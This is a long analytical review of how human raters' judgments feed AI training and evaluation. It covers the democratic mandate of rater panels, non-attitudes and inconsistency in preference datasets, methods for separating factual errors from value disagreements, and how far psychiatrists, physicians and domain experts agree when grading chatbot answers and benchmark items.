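The panel should be allowed to choose only between a correct answer and no answer. Coyne himself accepts that a group's discretion can have limits. The choice is also partly factual, so researchers could test whether a refusal makes users doubt the result or sends them to worse sources, and the panel should see the findings before it votes. Some members might still vote against answering only because they wrongly believe that the result is in doubt. A briefing on the audits and court cases would reduce that problem but not remove it.

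### Who gave raters a mandate?

An obvious objection to raters' claim to authority is that the public never asked them to represent it. InstructGPT's contractors had applied for paid work. Coyne agrees that a lone rater has no authority and that even a representative pool is unelected, so the pool's claim rests almost entirely on random selection. Some philosophers defend choosing legislators by lot. A panel of anonymous raters working under a confidentiality agreement would have a weaker claim than such a legislature, which citizens would know about and could argue with.

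Steingrüber and Baum think much of this debate confuses the problem of putting norms into a system with the problem of choosing them. Training on human preferences is a technique for the first, and it works whether experts or the public chose the norms. Hiring a thousand varied raters therefore doesn't make a system democratic. A real vote wouldn't end the argument either, because somebody has to decide who votes and how to count the votes, and people affected by the system might reasonably reject those rules too.

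They also argue that whether a developer needs a mandate depends on whether it coerces people. If an AI assistant refuses to buy meat, its user isn't coerced as long as they can switch to another assistant or walk to a shop. But if that assistant has become the standard way to shop, the people who set its rules may be coercing the user. A chatbot that won't name the winner of the 2020 election coerces nobody as long as people can quickly find the answer with a web search. A developer that decided the matter itself, and openly said so, would do little wrong. Extension is therefore easier to defend in this case than Coyne suggests, though it becomes harder to defend if all the main chatbots adopt the same refusal.

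Another objection is that the developer remains in charge, since it decides which role raters have and whether to act on what they say. Coyne replies that governments set up independent agencies and then don't interfere with them, and that companies could do the same. How a company responds to results it dislikes would show whether it has done so.

OpenAI's consultations do not pass that test. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a survey of more than 1,000 people worldwide. The company compared their views with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, and changed some of the rules they disagreed with. According to a secondary summary, LLMBase's *OpenAI collective alignment model spec update*, OpenAI declined two other changes that participants wanted, one of which would have allowed more tailored political content. OpenAI also agreed to consider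 and respond to the results of an earlier exercise in 2023, the Collective Intelligence Project's *AI Risk Prioritization*, which consulted 1,000 demographically representative Americans. Both exercises gave OpenAI useful evidence about public views, but neither let the public make any decisions. Even jury learning, which Gordon and colleagues proposed in 2022 and which is one of Coyne's own examples of authority, lets the developer choose which groups sit on the jury and in what proportions.

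### Answers with no preference behind them

Treating ratings as evidence about public views, or as having authority, assumes that raters have views to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) question this assumption in *Position*, drawing on survey research going back to the political scientist Philip Converse. He found in 1964 that people asked the same political question months apart often gave nearly unrelated answers. Many had no opinion and had answered to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes.

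Ghafouri and colleagues looked for non-attitudes in PRISM, a public dataset of people's scores for chatbot answers. They found 44 cases in which one rater had scored the same answer to the same prompt at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One rater gave 10, 50 and 100 to a chatbot's standard reply to "Hello". The researchers judged that 25 of the 44 cases had no preference behind them and that another 14 looked like preferences formed on the spot. A noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model got 87 and later 54, perhaps because it first seemed balanced and then evasive. The researchers studied only inconsistent cases and sorted them by their own reading, so these numbers don't show how common non-attitudes are.

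The easiest remedy is for developers to screen the questions. All 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar small talk were non-attitudes, and developers lose little by not asking people to score these on a 100-point scale. They can also let raters decline to choose. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), 550 raters had a neutral option and used it for 7 percent of about 23,000 judgments. A neutral mark can mean both options seem equally good or the rater has no idea, so it would help to offer these as separate answers. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) argues for studying ties as information in their own right.

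Screening people is harder because demographic, political and psychological traits barely predicted which raters were inconsistent. A developer therefore can't identify these raters at recruitment and has to repeat questions during the work. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5 to 8 percent of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat. In their example, repeating 5 percent adds $250 to the cost of a $5,000 project. The check only tests consistency, so a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "detailed" will pass easily even if the developer meant something else.

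Removing inconsistent raters can also change the majority verdict. In PluriHarms, a dataset of prompts that 100 people rated for harmfulness, the more consistent half gave scores about 13 points higher on average. Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6 percent of prompts. Their appendix gives 17 reversals when only the consistent half voted and 11 when only the inconsistent half did, but doesn't explain how these counts produce that percentage.

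Ghafouri and colleagues' measure of inconsistency in this analysis is also open to doubt. It compares how much a rater's scores vary within a topic, such as self-harm, with how much they vary across random selections of that rater's scores. A rater who gives every self-harm prompt 90 therefore looks more consistent than one who scores requests for safety advice differently from requests for instructions. A developer who filtered raters on this measure might remove some of the more discerning ones, end up with a stricter system, and believe it had only reduced noise. Ghafouri and colleagues say nobody yet knows whether such filtering improves reward models.

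How to treat a rater who wavers depends on the rater's role. If the role is to extend the developer's policy, wavering suggests that the rater hasn't learned it, and more training may help. On a question of fact, wavering makes the rater an unreliable source. In a survey of public views, "no settled opinion" is a finding and should be counted. A panel with authority to decide will include undecided people because the public does, and OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program update* notes that many teams gathering public input saw opinion shift, even from day to day. Removing wavering members would leave the decision to people who had already made up their minds, so the developer would do better to give the panel time and information and then ask again.

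## How can a factual error be told apart from a disagreement about values?

Two raters may give opposite answers because one clicked the wrong button or because they disagree about how to bring up a child, and the record looks the same either way. Correcting a wrong click improves the data, but "correcting" a view about raising children replaces the rater's values with the developer's, which only some projects have a good reason to do. To know which it is doing, a developer has to find out why the answers differ.

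### Five explanations of one split

Suppose a parent in England asks a chatbot, "Can I leave my eight-year-old at home alone for an hour?" Answer A explains that the law sets no minimum age, but that leaving a child alone is an offence if it puts the child at risk, and then suggests how to prepare an eight-year-old. Answer B says that eight is too young and suggests asking a neighbour. The developer has told raters to prefer helpful answers and avoid harmful ones. Ana picks A and Ben picks B. At least five things could explain this:

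- Ben made a slip. He missed the words "for an hour" and pictured the parent going away for the night.
- Ben has a false belief. He thinks English law forbids leaving any child under 12 alone, so he takes A to be wrong.
- The question is ambiguous. "Can I" may ask what the law allows or what a sensible parent would do. Ana judged the answers as legal information and Ben judged them as parenting advice.
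- They read the criterion differently. To Ana, a harmful answer is one that will probably get a child hurt. To Ben, it is one that makes an accident any more likely.
- They weigh the same considerations differently. Ana and Ben agree about the law, the question and the meaning of "harmful". They expect the same small risk of an accident and the same gain in the child's independence, and Ben minds the risk more.

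Slips and false beliefs are factual errors, which Ben would withdraw if somebody pointed them out. If Ana and Ben give different weights to the same considerations, they disagree about values. If the question is ambiguous or a criterion is loose, they have each given a reasonable answer to a different question. This is neither a factual error nor a value disagreement, and the remedy is to rewrite the question or the instructions. More than one explanation can also apply at once. Ben may be wrong about the law and also more cautious than Ana, in which case learning the law won't change his mark.

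### Tests a developer can run

The easiest test is to show Ben the same pair again a few weeks later. If he misread it the first time, he will probably read it correctly now and change his mark. If he repeats his mark, a momentary mistake is unlikely, but the mark could still come from a false belief about the law or a conviction about parenting, since both can last. A changed mark is also hard to interpret, because raters with no settled view sometimes change their marks even when they read carefully.

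The developer also has to repeat the question in the same format. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, split 720 pairs of answers among 33 graduate students, who judged the same pairs in two formats, choosing between the answers in one and scoring each answer out of five in the other. The preference implied by a student's scores matched that student's direct choice only 60 percent of the time, which is about how often two different students agreed when comparing the same pair (59 percent). Most mismatches involved a tie in one format, but in about 12 percent of all judgments the student's scores favored one answer and the direct choice favored the other. The pairs that sharply divided students in one format were mostly not the pairs that did so in the other, so how ambiguous a pair is depends partly on how the developer asks about it.

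Asking raters for their reasons can immediately expose a slip or a false belief. If Ben writes "it's illegal under 12", the developer can check that claim. Reasons can also show that raters read a criterion differently, especially if they have to say which rule they used. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes recording which guidelines the rater applied to each item. But if Ben writes only "B is safer", all five explanations are still possible. Raters can also think of a respectable reason after they have chosen, so the reason they write down may not be the one that moved them.

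If the developer suspects that a rater holds a false belief, it can supply the missing fact and ask again. If Ben switches to A after reading the government's guidance, his belief about the law was probably decisive. If he stays with B, either the belief didn't matter much or he doesn't trust the guidance. But a paid rater may also switch because he takes the correction as a hint about which answer the developer wants. The developer could measure this effect by showing other raters a true but irrelevant fact and counting how many switch.

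Splitting the question into parts is the most direct way to check whether raters weigh considerations differently. The developer can ask separately whether A states the law correctly, what the parent wanted to know, how likely an accident is and which answer is better overall. If Ana and Ben agree on all the parts but differ on the whole, they probably weigh the parts differently, unless the developer left out a consideration that matters to one of them. But raters may pick a favorite first and then fill in the parts to match. Zhang and colleagues mention an earlier finding that raters' marks for correctness almost perfectly match their marks for overall quality. This could be because raters care about correctness above everything else, or because they call the answers they like correct.

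All these tests look at one pair at a time. Over many pairs, a developer can also look for groups of raters who consistently side together, and statistical methods can search for these groups without an answer key. Random mistakes don't produce such groups, so if Ben and the same ten colleagues side together on every question about children, something they share explains it. They may share an outlook on parenting, but they could equally have relied on the same website that misstates the law.

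### VariErr: would raters stand by their own reasons?

In *VARIERR NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) had raters explain their answers in writing and then review them. The raters judged whether a premise makes a hypothesis true, makes it false or leaves it open; they did not compare chatbot answers. The researchers chose 500 items on which earlier raters had disagreed, so they expected some disagreement to return.

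The four raters were master's students in computational linguistics and the paper's first author. In the first round, they gave each item one or more labels and wrote a one-sentence reason for each label, which produced 1,933 reasons. At least a month later, each rater read all the reasons, including their own, without names attached and said whether each one made sense for its label. They may not have recognized their own reasons. The researchers counted a label as an error if nobody who had chosen it still approved of their own reason.

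In one item, the premise is that newspaper preprints might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents each, and the hypothesis is that they can cost as much as $5. Two raters answered "open" because the premise gives only a low price. One answered "true" and one answered "false". These last two raters rejected their own reasons in the second round, so the researchers recorded two errors. Yet two of the other three raters approved the reason for "false" that its author had rejected.

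Overall, raters did not approve 221 of their own 1,933 reasons (11 percent). They had used 878 different labels across the 500 items, and 129 of these (15 percent) were errors by the researchers' definition. Weber-Genzel and colleagues also report self-identified errors on 188 of the 500 items (38 percent). That is more items than there were wrong labels, so this figure presumably counts every item with at least one reason that its own rater did not approve.

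Removing the rejected labels raised Krippendorff's alpha from 0.35 to 0.50. But items still had 1.5 labels each on average, down from 1.76, so most of the variety came from labels that at least one rater defended twice.

This method misses any error that a rater stands by. It may have missed many on "open", where 153 reasons failed to win approval from their author or from most colleagues. For 92 of them, the author still approved but most colleagues didn't. The method may also treat a sound reason as an error, since a rater who reads three opposing reasons may give up a sound one. The work was slow, taking each of the four raters about 41 hours, or about 20 minutes of combined labor per item. The study separated errors from defensible readings of a sentence but didn't test values, so it doesn't establish that the method would work as well for Ana and Ben.

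### People and programs as error detectors

Weber-Genzel and colleagues then tested whether cheaper detectors could find the same 129 errors. Each detector ranked the 878 labels from most to least suspicious. The table gives the number of real errors among each detector's top 100 and its average precision, which is higher when errors rank above valid labels throughout the list.

| Detector | Errors in top 100 | Average precision (%) |
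|---|---|---|
| Random order | 15 | 14.7 |
| Datamaps, which tracks how readily a small model learns each label | 24 | 22.8 |
| GPT-3.5, reading the reasons | 21 | 17.6 |
| GPT-4, reading the reasons | 46 | 31.3 |
| Votes of 100 crowdworkers | 35 | 32.5 |
| Votes of the four raters | 42 | 40.8 |
| Colleagues' approval of the reasons | 47 | 46.5 |

GPT-4 did as well as the raters' colleagues on the labels ranked most likely to be errors, but worse further down the ranking. Three trained colleagues also did better than a hundred crowdworkers, although only the colleagues had seen the reasons for the labels. Using Datamaps to break ties among the four raters' votes gave the highest average precision, 50.4 percent. Developers should not delete labels just because one of these detectors flags them, since even the most accurate list of 100 suspected errors included 53 labels that a rater still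 stood behind.

*EVADE* (Zuo, Plank and Peng, 2025) used language models for the whole procedure. Four open models wrote reasons for the labels on the same 500 items, then scored how well each reason supported its label. The models could decline to write a reason for a label, but three of them wrote reasons for all three labels on every item, and the fourth did so on almost every item. They rated these reasons highly when scoring them one at a time, with averages from 0.71 to 0.85 out of 1. The averages fell to between 0.50 and 0.73 when a model scored all its reasons for an item together.

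When a developer asks raters for reasons, a plausible reason is weak evidence for a label, because a competent writer can produce one for any label, and a rater with a chatbot can do so in seconds. Reasons are easier to judge when compared with reasons for other labels. Zuo and colleagues also report that removing the errors their models found improved later training more than removing the errors people had found. They measured improvement by how well the trained model predicted the spread of human labels, which is useful but doesn't establish which labels were mistakes.

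### Whose standard makes it an error?

The number and pattern of errors in these data depend on who decides what an error is. In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed the same labels under two definitions, counting a label as an error either if it departed from the consensus or if the rater who gave it later rejected it. For each definition, they estimated how much of the error depended on the item and on the rater's stable habits. For the consensus definition, they also estimated how much depended on momentary lapses.

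When an error meant a label that differed from the consensus, errors depended mostly on the item. The odds of an error were about nine times higher on ambiguous items, though that number is inflated because the researchers inferred ambiguity from the same labels. When an error meant a label that the rater's own later verdict contradicted, the odds were about a third lower on ambiguous items. Raters often disagreed with the majority on those items, but their labels reflected what they thought.

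Differences between raters followed the reverse pattern. A rater one standard deviation above the average had about 1.3 times the usual odds of departing from the consensus, but about 3.3 times the usual odds of rejecting their own work. I would not want a developer to dismiss raters on this number, because it comes from only four people and a high rate of rejection could reflect either carelessness or honesty. Raters would also stop admitting mistakes if they learned that people were dismissed for it.

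Chew and colleagues also propose a test for camps that uses raters' judgments of each other's reasons. The test adjusts for confusing items, raters who write poor reasons and raters who judge generously, then checks whether particular pairs still approve of each other's reasons unusually often. Such pairs may share a way of reading the items. The test would be more convincing with a larger group, since four raters make only six pairs.

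### What people who compare answers disagree about

Preference data are messier than inference labels. Zhang and colleagues studied two datasets and found that raters' preferences clearly diverged on 39 percent of pairs in MultiPref and 24 percent in HelpSteer2. They identified ten causes by reading 100 of these splits from each dataset, and three of them then classified 50 more from each. A split could have several causes, so the percentage columns below add up to more than 100. The right-hand column, which is not part of their taxonomy, gives the most likely match among the five explanations for Ana and Ben.

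| Cause of the split | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified request | 20% | 22% | Ambiguous item |
| Length | 38% | 44% | Different weights |
| Format | 20% | 32% | Different weights |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% | Different weights |
| Technical depth | 10% | 10% | Ambiguous item or different weights |
| Refusing on grounds of safety | 16% | 0% | Reading of "harmful", or different weights |
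| Refusing for lack of ability | 4% | 4% | False belief or different weights |
| One answer complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% | Reading of "harmful", or different weights |
| Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% | Different weights |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% | Slip, false belief or different weights |

Most of these disagreements are about matters less weighty than ethics, such as whether a reply should use headings. They still count as value disagreements for a developer's purposes, because no fact would settle them. Even errors don't always produce factual disagreements. Zhang and colleagues point out that one rater may overlook an error while another sees it and thinks it minor. Only the rater who overlooked it needs correcting. The three researchers also sometimes disagreed about why raters had split, reaching a kappa of only about 0.6 when they sorted the same cases.

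Reward models are poor at detecting when raters disagree. Zhang and colleagues measured how well they identify pairs of answers that split raters, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Ordinary Bradley-Terry models scored 0.46 and 0.48 on the two datasets. Models that return a spread of scores reached 0.62 and 0.58, and predicted which answer a rater would choose just as well. Those scores are still not far above guessing, and a wide spread doesn't show why the raters split. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a model that predicts a probability for every point on a rating scale, which could in principle represent two camps as two peaks.

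AI judges, which many developers use to compare systems, have a similar weakness. Zhang and colleagues tested one on MultiPref, and it named a winner in 74 percent of the pairs that human raters disagreed on and 73 percent of those they agreed on. This can penalize sensible behaviour, such as a chatbot asking whether the parent's ambiguous "Can I" is about the law or good sense. In a small sample from one benchmark, answers that asked the user to clarify an underspecified request lost five times out of six.

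### When both answers are acceptable

Forcing raters to choose can also create disagreements. In *Beyond the Binary* (Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues, 2024), three people sorted 150 pairs of answers from six datasets. They judged that 106 of the requests had more than one correct answer, and that in 26 pairs the two answers paraphrased each other. If one rater picks "fall" as the best season and another picks "autumn", they don't actually disagree. A widely used reward model tracked people's preferences less closely when several answers were correct (a correlation of 0.57) than when only one was (0.80).

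In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) let participants accept more than one answer instead of forcing them to choose. They gave 20 Malaysian participants questions based on local online discussions about topics such as religion, language and work. Each question came with three AI-written answers, and participants marked each answer as acceptable or not and wrote a short reason. Three participants judged each of the 107 questions in the final data. On 85 questions (79 percent), at least two answers were each accepted by two or more of the three participants. If a developer had kept only the most popular answer to those questions, it would have discarded at least one other that most of the participants judging it accepted.

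The 79 percent is little evidence of a hidden pattern, because it follows almost entirely from how often participants accepted answers. They accepted 625 of 963, or 65 percent. If they had ticked boxes at random at that rate, each answer would have had about a 72 percent chance of winning a majority, and about 80 percent of questions would have had two or more such answers. The result is similar for unanimous approval, which two or more answers won on 21 percent of questions, compared with about 18 percent under random ticking.

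When Chua and colleagues allowed people to accept more than one answer, they did so in 70 percent of cases. Ana and Ben might each accept both answers about the eight-year-old, in which case their opposite marks would record only a mild preference. Asking which answers they find acceptable is an easy way to find out, but it doesn't detect false beliefs. Chua and colleagues told participants that there was no single correct answer, so an acceptance based on a mistake counted as much as any other.

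### Turning a value disagreement into an error

A developer can avoid some of the work of telling errors from disagreements about values by deciding in advance what it wants from raters. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes descriptive annotation, which records what raters believe, from prescriptive annotation, in which raters apply the developer's written rule whether or not they agree with it.

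In one study, researchers showed the difference by giving the same 200 Twitter posts to three groups of 20 people. The first group answered "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?", and their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.20. The other two groups judged whether each post met the criteria for hate speech. Kappa was 0.15 for the group given only a short definition and 0.78 for the group given detailed guidelines. Asking people to apply criteria improved agreement only when the criteria were detailed.

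Now suppose the developer of the parenting chatbot writes a rule that raters should prefer answers discouraging parents from leaving a child under ten alone. Ana still picks A. Her choice now counts as an error, although her view of parenting hasn't changed and nobody has shown that it is mistaken. This is because raters are now judging which answer follows the rule instead of which is better, and that question has a correct answer. Ben picks B and is marked correct, even if his only reason is a mistaken belief about the law.

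This is reasonable when raters have the role Coyne calls extension. But Ana's error, like a wrong answer on the test items about eating meat, shows only that she didn't follow the policy. And a kappa of 0.78 doesn't mean that people now agree about hate speech.

Rules also leave gaps, which raters fill with their own judgment. Röttger and colleagues mention that even legal definitions of hate speech leave some room for interpretation, and that Facebook's guidelines for moderators ran to 300 pages. Descriptive annotation has no rule to check a mark against, so Ben's false belief enters the data as one more opinion. A developer that wants informed opinions has to give raters the facts first, or at least ask for their reasons.

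### Can facts and values be separated at all?

Some philosophers would object that facts and values can't be cleanly separated. Hilary Putnam argued that a word like "cruel" describes and condemns at the same time, and that nobody can use it competently without understanding the condemnation. "Neglect" is such a word, so if Ben says that answer A encourages neglect, he is claiming something about both what might happen to the child and what parents owe their children, and he may not be able to state the two claims separately. Even the legal test, whether the child is "at risk", depends on how much risk is acceptable.

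Values also affect how much evidence people ask for. Someone who thinks missing a danger is far worse than raising a false alarm will call an hour alone dangerous for a child on less evidence than someone who worries about overprotected children. These two people could read the same accident statistics and still answer "Is it dangerous?" differently, even though the question seems to belong in the factual half of a test.

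I think the objection is right about many words, but the developer can still find particular claims that are false whatever the rater values, without sorting every judgment into a factual part and an evaluative part. Chua and colleagues use the year of Malaysia's independence as an example. Malaya became independent in 1957, and Malaysia was formed in 1963 when Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore joined it. The better answer depends on which event one takes to be the founding of the country, and people in Sabah may have good reason to see it differently from people in Kuala Lumpur. A rater who accepts 1957 and rejects 1963 has taken a side in that disagreement, whereas accepting 1975 is a factual error whichever event one chooses.

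Ben's belief that the law forbids leaving a child under 12 alone is a factual error, like the answer 1975. It is false whatever one's view of parenting, so the developer can show him the law and ask him to judge the pair again. If he still prefers B because he thinks an hour alone is neglect, the developer may disagree with him, and overrule him if it hired him to apply its policy. But it should not record his choice as a factual error unless it can name another claim he relies on and show him the evidence against it.

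## Do qualified experts agree with one another?

A family lawyer would know that English law sets no minimum age for leaving a child alone, so hiring lawyers would probably have prevented Ben's mistake. But two lawyers could still disagree, as Ana and Ben did, about how much risk is acceptable. Most evidence on whether experts agree about AI outputs comes from medicine, where raters need specialist knowledge but many of their judgments are about how to treat people.

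### Three psychiatrists and 360 responses

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to score 360 chatbot responses to messages about mental health, 90 each from GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2. The researchers wrote the messages, varying how serious the problem was and how openly the user described it. One user with a drinking problem mentions only bad mornings and the looks his wife gives him, while another says he is drinking far more than he used to.

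The psychiatrists began with a 90-minute calibration session, in which they went through the rating scales, practised on extra examples and discussed where their scores differed. Each then scored the responses alone on eight factors, from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), without knowing which model had written them.

The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between the responses rather than from differences between raters or chance. A value of 1 means that raters give identical scores, and by a common rule of thumb, anything below 0.40 is poor. The table shows the intraclass correlation for a single rater's scores, along with each psychiatrist's average score.

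| Factor | Single-rater reliability | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and ethical disclaimers | 0.087 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
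| Actionability and encouragement | 0.274 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

Reliability was poor on every factor. Averaging the three psychiatrists' scores raised it to between 0.223 and 0.556, which is at best fair.

The three psychiatrists disagreed more about suicide and self-harm than about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Their scores were on average 0.598 points from the group's mean for responses about suicidal thoughts, 0.566 for self-harm and 0.461 for ADHD. Jafari and colleagues suggest that psychiatrists tolerate different amounts of risk and hold different views on how directive a chatbot should be in a crisis. The gap between suicide and ADHD is probably real (the 95 percent interval runs from 0.024 to 0.256), but it is only about a seventh of a point on a five-point scale. Jafari and colleagues also claim in their abstract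 that suicide and self-harm divided the psychiatrists more than anything else, although the psychiatrists disagreed slightly more, at 0.602, about responses that might reinforce hallucinations. The ten responses that divided them most support the claim better, since seven were about suicide or self-harm.

Each psychiatrist then gave an interview of 45 to 60 minutes, and the researchers identified three clinical outlooks. Rater A asked first whether a response could hurt someone, and was fairly generous to those that could not. Rater B cared most about whether the user would go on to seek help, and thought a safe but cold response might make them close the chat. Rater C emphasised culture and circumstances, reasoning that a response that suits one community may be wrong for another.

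### What counts as a disclaimer?

The psychiatrists differed most on "boundaries", which covers how clearly a response explains the chatbot's limits and when to see a professional. Rater C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 responses (92 percent), including 163 of the 170 that Rater A gave a 4.

In the interview, Rater C said that a high score required the chatbot to remind users that it was an AI and not a professional, and was surprised that so few responses did. Rater C wanted this reminder every time because a chatbot cannot determine how isolated its user is or whom else they might consult. Rater A was satisfied if a response suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy.

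Jafari and colleagues call this a site of "irreducible normative conflict", but the rubric is partly at fault. A score of 2 is for a response that has no disclaimer and oversteps into diagnosis or treatment plans, while a 4 requires "a clear role statement" in substance, as well as a referral when one is needed. Suppose a response never mentions being an AI, diagnoses nothing and recommends seeing a doctor. It seems to fall short of a 4 because it has no disclaimer, but it doesn't really fit a 2 because it hasn't overstepped. The psychiatrists had to decide which half of the description mattered more, and their values probably influenced that decision. This is the loose criterion from the list of five explanations for Ana and Ben.

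A written rule would resolve most of this disagreement, as detailed guidelines did for hate speech. A rule that allowed a 4 only for responses in which the chatbot says it is an AI would adopt Rater C's standard, and one that accepted a referral instead would adopt Rater A's. The rule's author would therefore be deciding how often a chatbot should interrupt a distressed person to say that it is an AI.

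Jafari and colleagues doubt that more discussion would have helped, because one psychiatrist would have had to abandon a clinical philosophy. They didn't bring the three raters together after the scoring to test this. Discussion might have revealed the gap in the rubric quickly, and people can agree on a rule for a chatbot while still practising differently.

### How far the study supports its conclusion

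The psychiatrists might have produced consistent preference data even though their scores had low reliability. The version of the intraclass correlation used in this study is lower when one rater is uniformly stricter than the others. Suppose one psychiatrist gives three responses 3, 4 and 5, and another gives them 1, 2 and 3. The reliability of these scores is 0.33, which counts as poor, but both psychiatrists rank the responses in the same order, so their pairwise choices would give a reward model identical training data.

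Strictness can't explain all of the disagreement. The psychiatrists had similar average scores for active listening, but reliability was still only 0.295. On boundaries, Rater C gave so many 2s that about 85 percent of all possible pairs of responses would be tied. Rater C's scores therefore rarely contradict Rater A's order, but they hardly support it either. Rater C might have had clear preferences if asked to choose between two responses, but nobody asked for those choices. Dsouza and Kovatchev's study of graduate students found that people's scores are a poor guide to their direct choices.

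Reliability also falls when the responses hardly differ, and kappa has a similar weakness. The average scores for both kinds of harm were close to 4 or above, which suggests that the psychiatrists found most responses fairly safe. If so, they had little real variation to agree on.

The paper also describes the harm scales in two incompatible ways. Its methods section and the full rubric in the appendix give 5 to a response with no foreseeable harm. But the discussion of Rater C treats high harm scores as signs of more harm, and concludes that Rater C saw the responses as more dangerous and less therapeutic than the others did. The appendix must be right unless Rater C thought that almost every response from four mainstream chatbots was likely to cause death or irreversible injury. If the appendix is right, Rater C saw the least harm of the three and was strict mainly about boundaries and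 empathy. That combination of views is sensible, but it isn't the consistently severe outlook that the paper describes.

With only three raters, the study can't separate the effects of a rater's outlook from other differences between individuals. Raters A and C both specialise in child and adolescent psychiatry, so a developer could not have predicted their differences over boundaries from their specialties alone. None of the psychiatrists scored the same response twice, so the study can't measure how much of their disagreement was momentary inconsistency. Jafari and colleagues acknowledge these limits and call their result an existence proof. It shows that three qualified people can go through a careful calibration session and still apply a safety criterion in very different ways. It doesn't establish how common this is or whether better instructions would reduce it.

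### Physicians grading one criterion at a time

OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) provides a much larger comparison. Physicians read a conversation about health and a chatbot's response, then marked whether the response met a written criterion. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analyzed 60,896 of these marks by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases. Nearly all cases had two graders, and the graders disagreed on 22.5 percent of them.

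Much of that agreement could be due to chance. Physicians marked the criterion as met 77 percent of the time, and two physicians marking at random at that rate would agree on about 65 percent of cases. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is therefore roughly 0.36. OpenAI reported agreement between physicians of 55 to 75 percent, apparently on a measure that weights met and unmet criteria equally.

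Physicians differed little in overall strictness, unlike the psychiatrists. The physician's identity explained only 2.4 percent of the variation in marks, and the criterion explained 15.8 percent. The remaining 81.8 percent depended on the case or on chance. Borgohain and Mariathas found seven physicians whose marking was unusual, but excluding their marks reduced disagreement by just 0.06 percentage points. Dismissing the harshest or most lenient doctors would therefore do little to improve agreement. A yes-or-no question about one criterion may leave less room for personal standards than a five-point scale for boundaries.

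The 2.4 percent figure doesn't rule out differences in clinical outlook like those among the psychiatrists. Two physicians could be equally strict overall while one is harsher on responses that alarm patients and the other on responses that reassure them. That difference would count towards the 81.8 percent, as would random lapses. Nobody can separate the two because no physician graded the same case twice.

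Borgohain and Mariathas also checked whether physicians agreed more when grading within their own specialty, and found that they did not. They had to guess each physician's specialty from the cases OpenAI had assigned, so they could easily have missed a real effect.

Missing information made a clearer difference. In a separate exercise, physicians had labeled some of the conversations by the kind of uncertainty involved. Where a user had left out relevant details or phrased something ambiguously, graders disagreed on 28.0 percent of cases. Where the only uncertainty was in medicine itself, they disagreed on 13.4 percent, almost the same as where there was no uncertainty (13.2 percent). One possible reason is that physicians who know the evidence is inconclusive can agree that a response should say so. But if a patient doesn't say whether she is pregnant, one physician may assume she isn't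 while another thinks the chatbot should have asked.

Developers can reduce this kind of disagreement by adding the missing details to the test question, or by telling raters to reward responses that ask for them. The reduction is likely to be small, since these labels explained only about 3 percent of the variation in disagreement.

More recent medical benchmarks still depend on physicians' criteria. HealthBench Professional, OpenAI's successor to HealthBench, has 525 cases based on clinicians' questions. According to *InclusionMed* (2026), it scores each response against a rubric that physicians developed for that case. Specific rubrics leave graders less to interpret, but the physicians who write them settle many of the disputed points in advance. In *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese benchmark, two separate groups of physicians graded the same responses to 250 cases, and their agreement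 was substantial but uneven. The responses that were difficult to grade were often plausible overall but left something implicit, such as when to go to hospital or which medicines to avoid. Raters A and C had similarly disagreed about whether a response can meet a requirement without stating it.

### When the question has a right answer

Credentials should be most useful for questions of fact. GPQA, a widely used test of AI systems, has 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written by specialists. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), other people who had or were pursuing doctorates in the relevant field answered 65 percent correctly. Skilled people from outside the field, who could search the web and spent more than half an hour per question on average, answered 34 percent correctly, compared with the 25 percent expected from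 guessing.

This is good evidence that expertise matters, and that a search engine is a poor substitute for it on hard questions. But the experts disagreed with the answer key on about a third of the questions. Their score rises to 74 percent after discounting questions where they later identified a mistake. If a developer used such questions as an entry test with an 80 percent pass mark, a typical expert would fail.

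Many developers use GPQA Diamond, the subset of 198 questions that both expert reviewers answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. Requiring independent experts to agree is a sensible way to remove bad questions. But because the questions were selected this way, those experts' perfect score on the subset is not evidence of how accurate experts are.

Humanity's Last Exam shows what can happen when the experts who check questions have too little time. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI collected its 2,500 very difficult questions from specialists in many fields. FutureHouse, a company that builds AI research tools, audited the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions with help from its own literature-search system and independent experts. Ríos (2025) reports in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* that peer-reviewed research directly contradicted around 30 percent of the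 official answers and supported around 50 percent, while the other 20 percent depended on interpretation.

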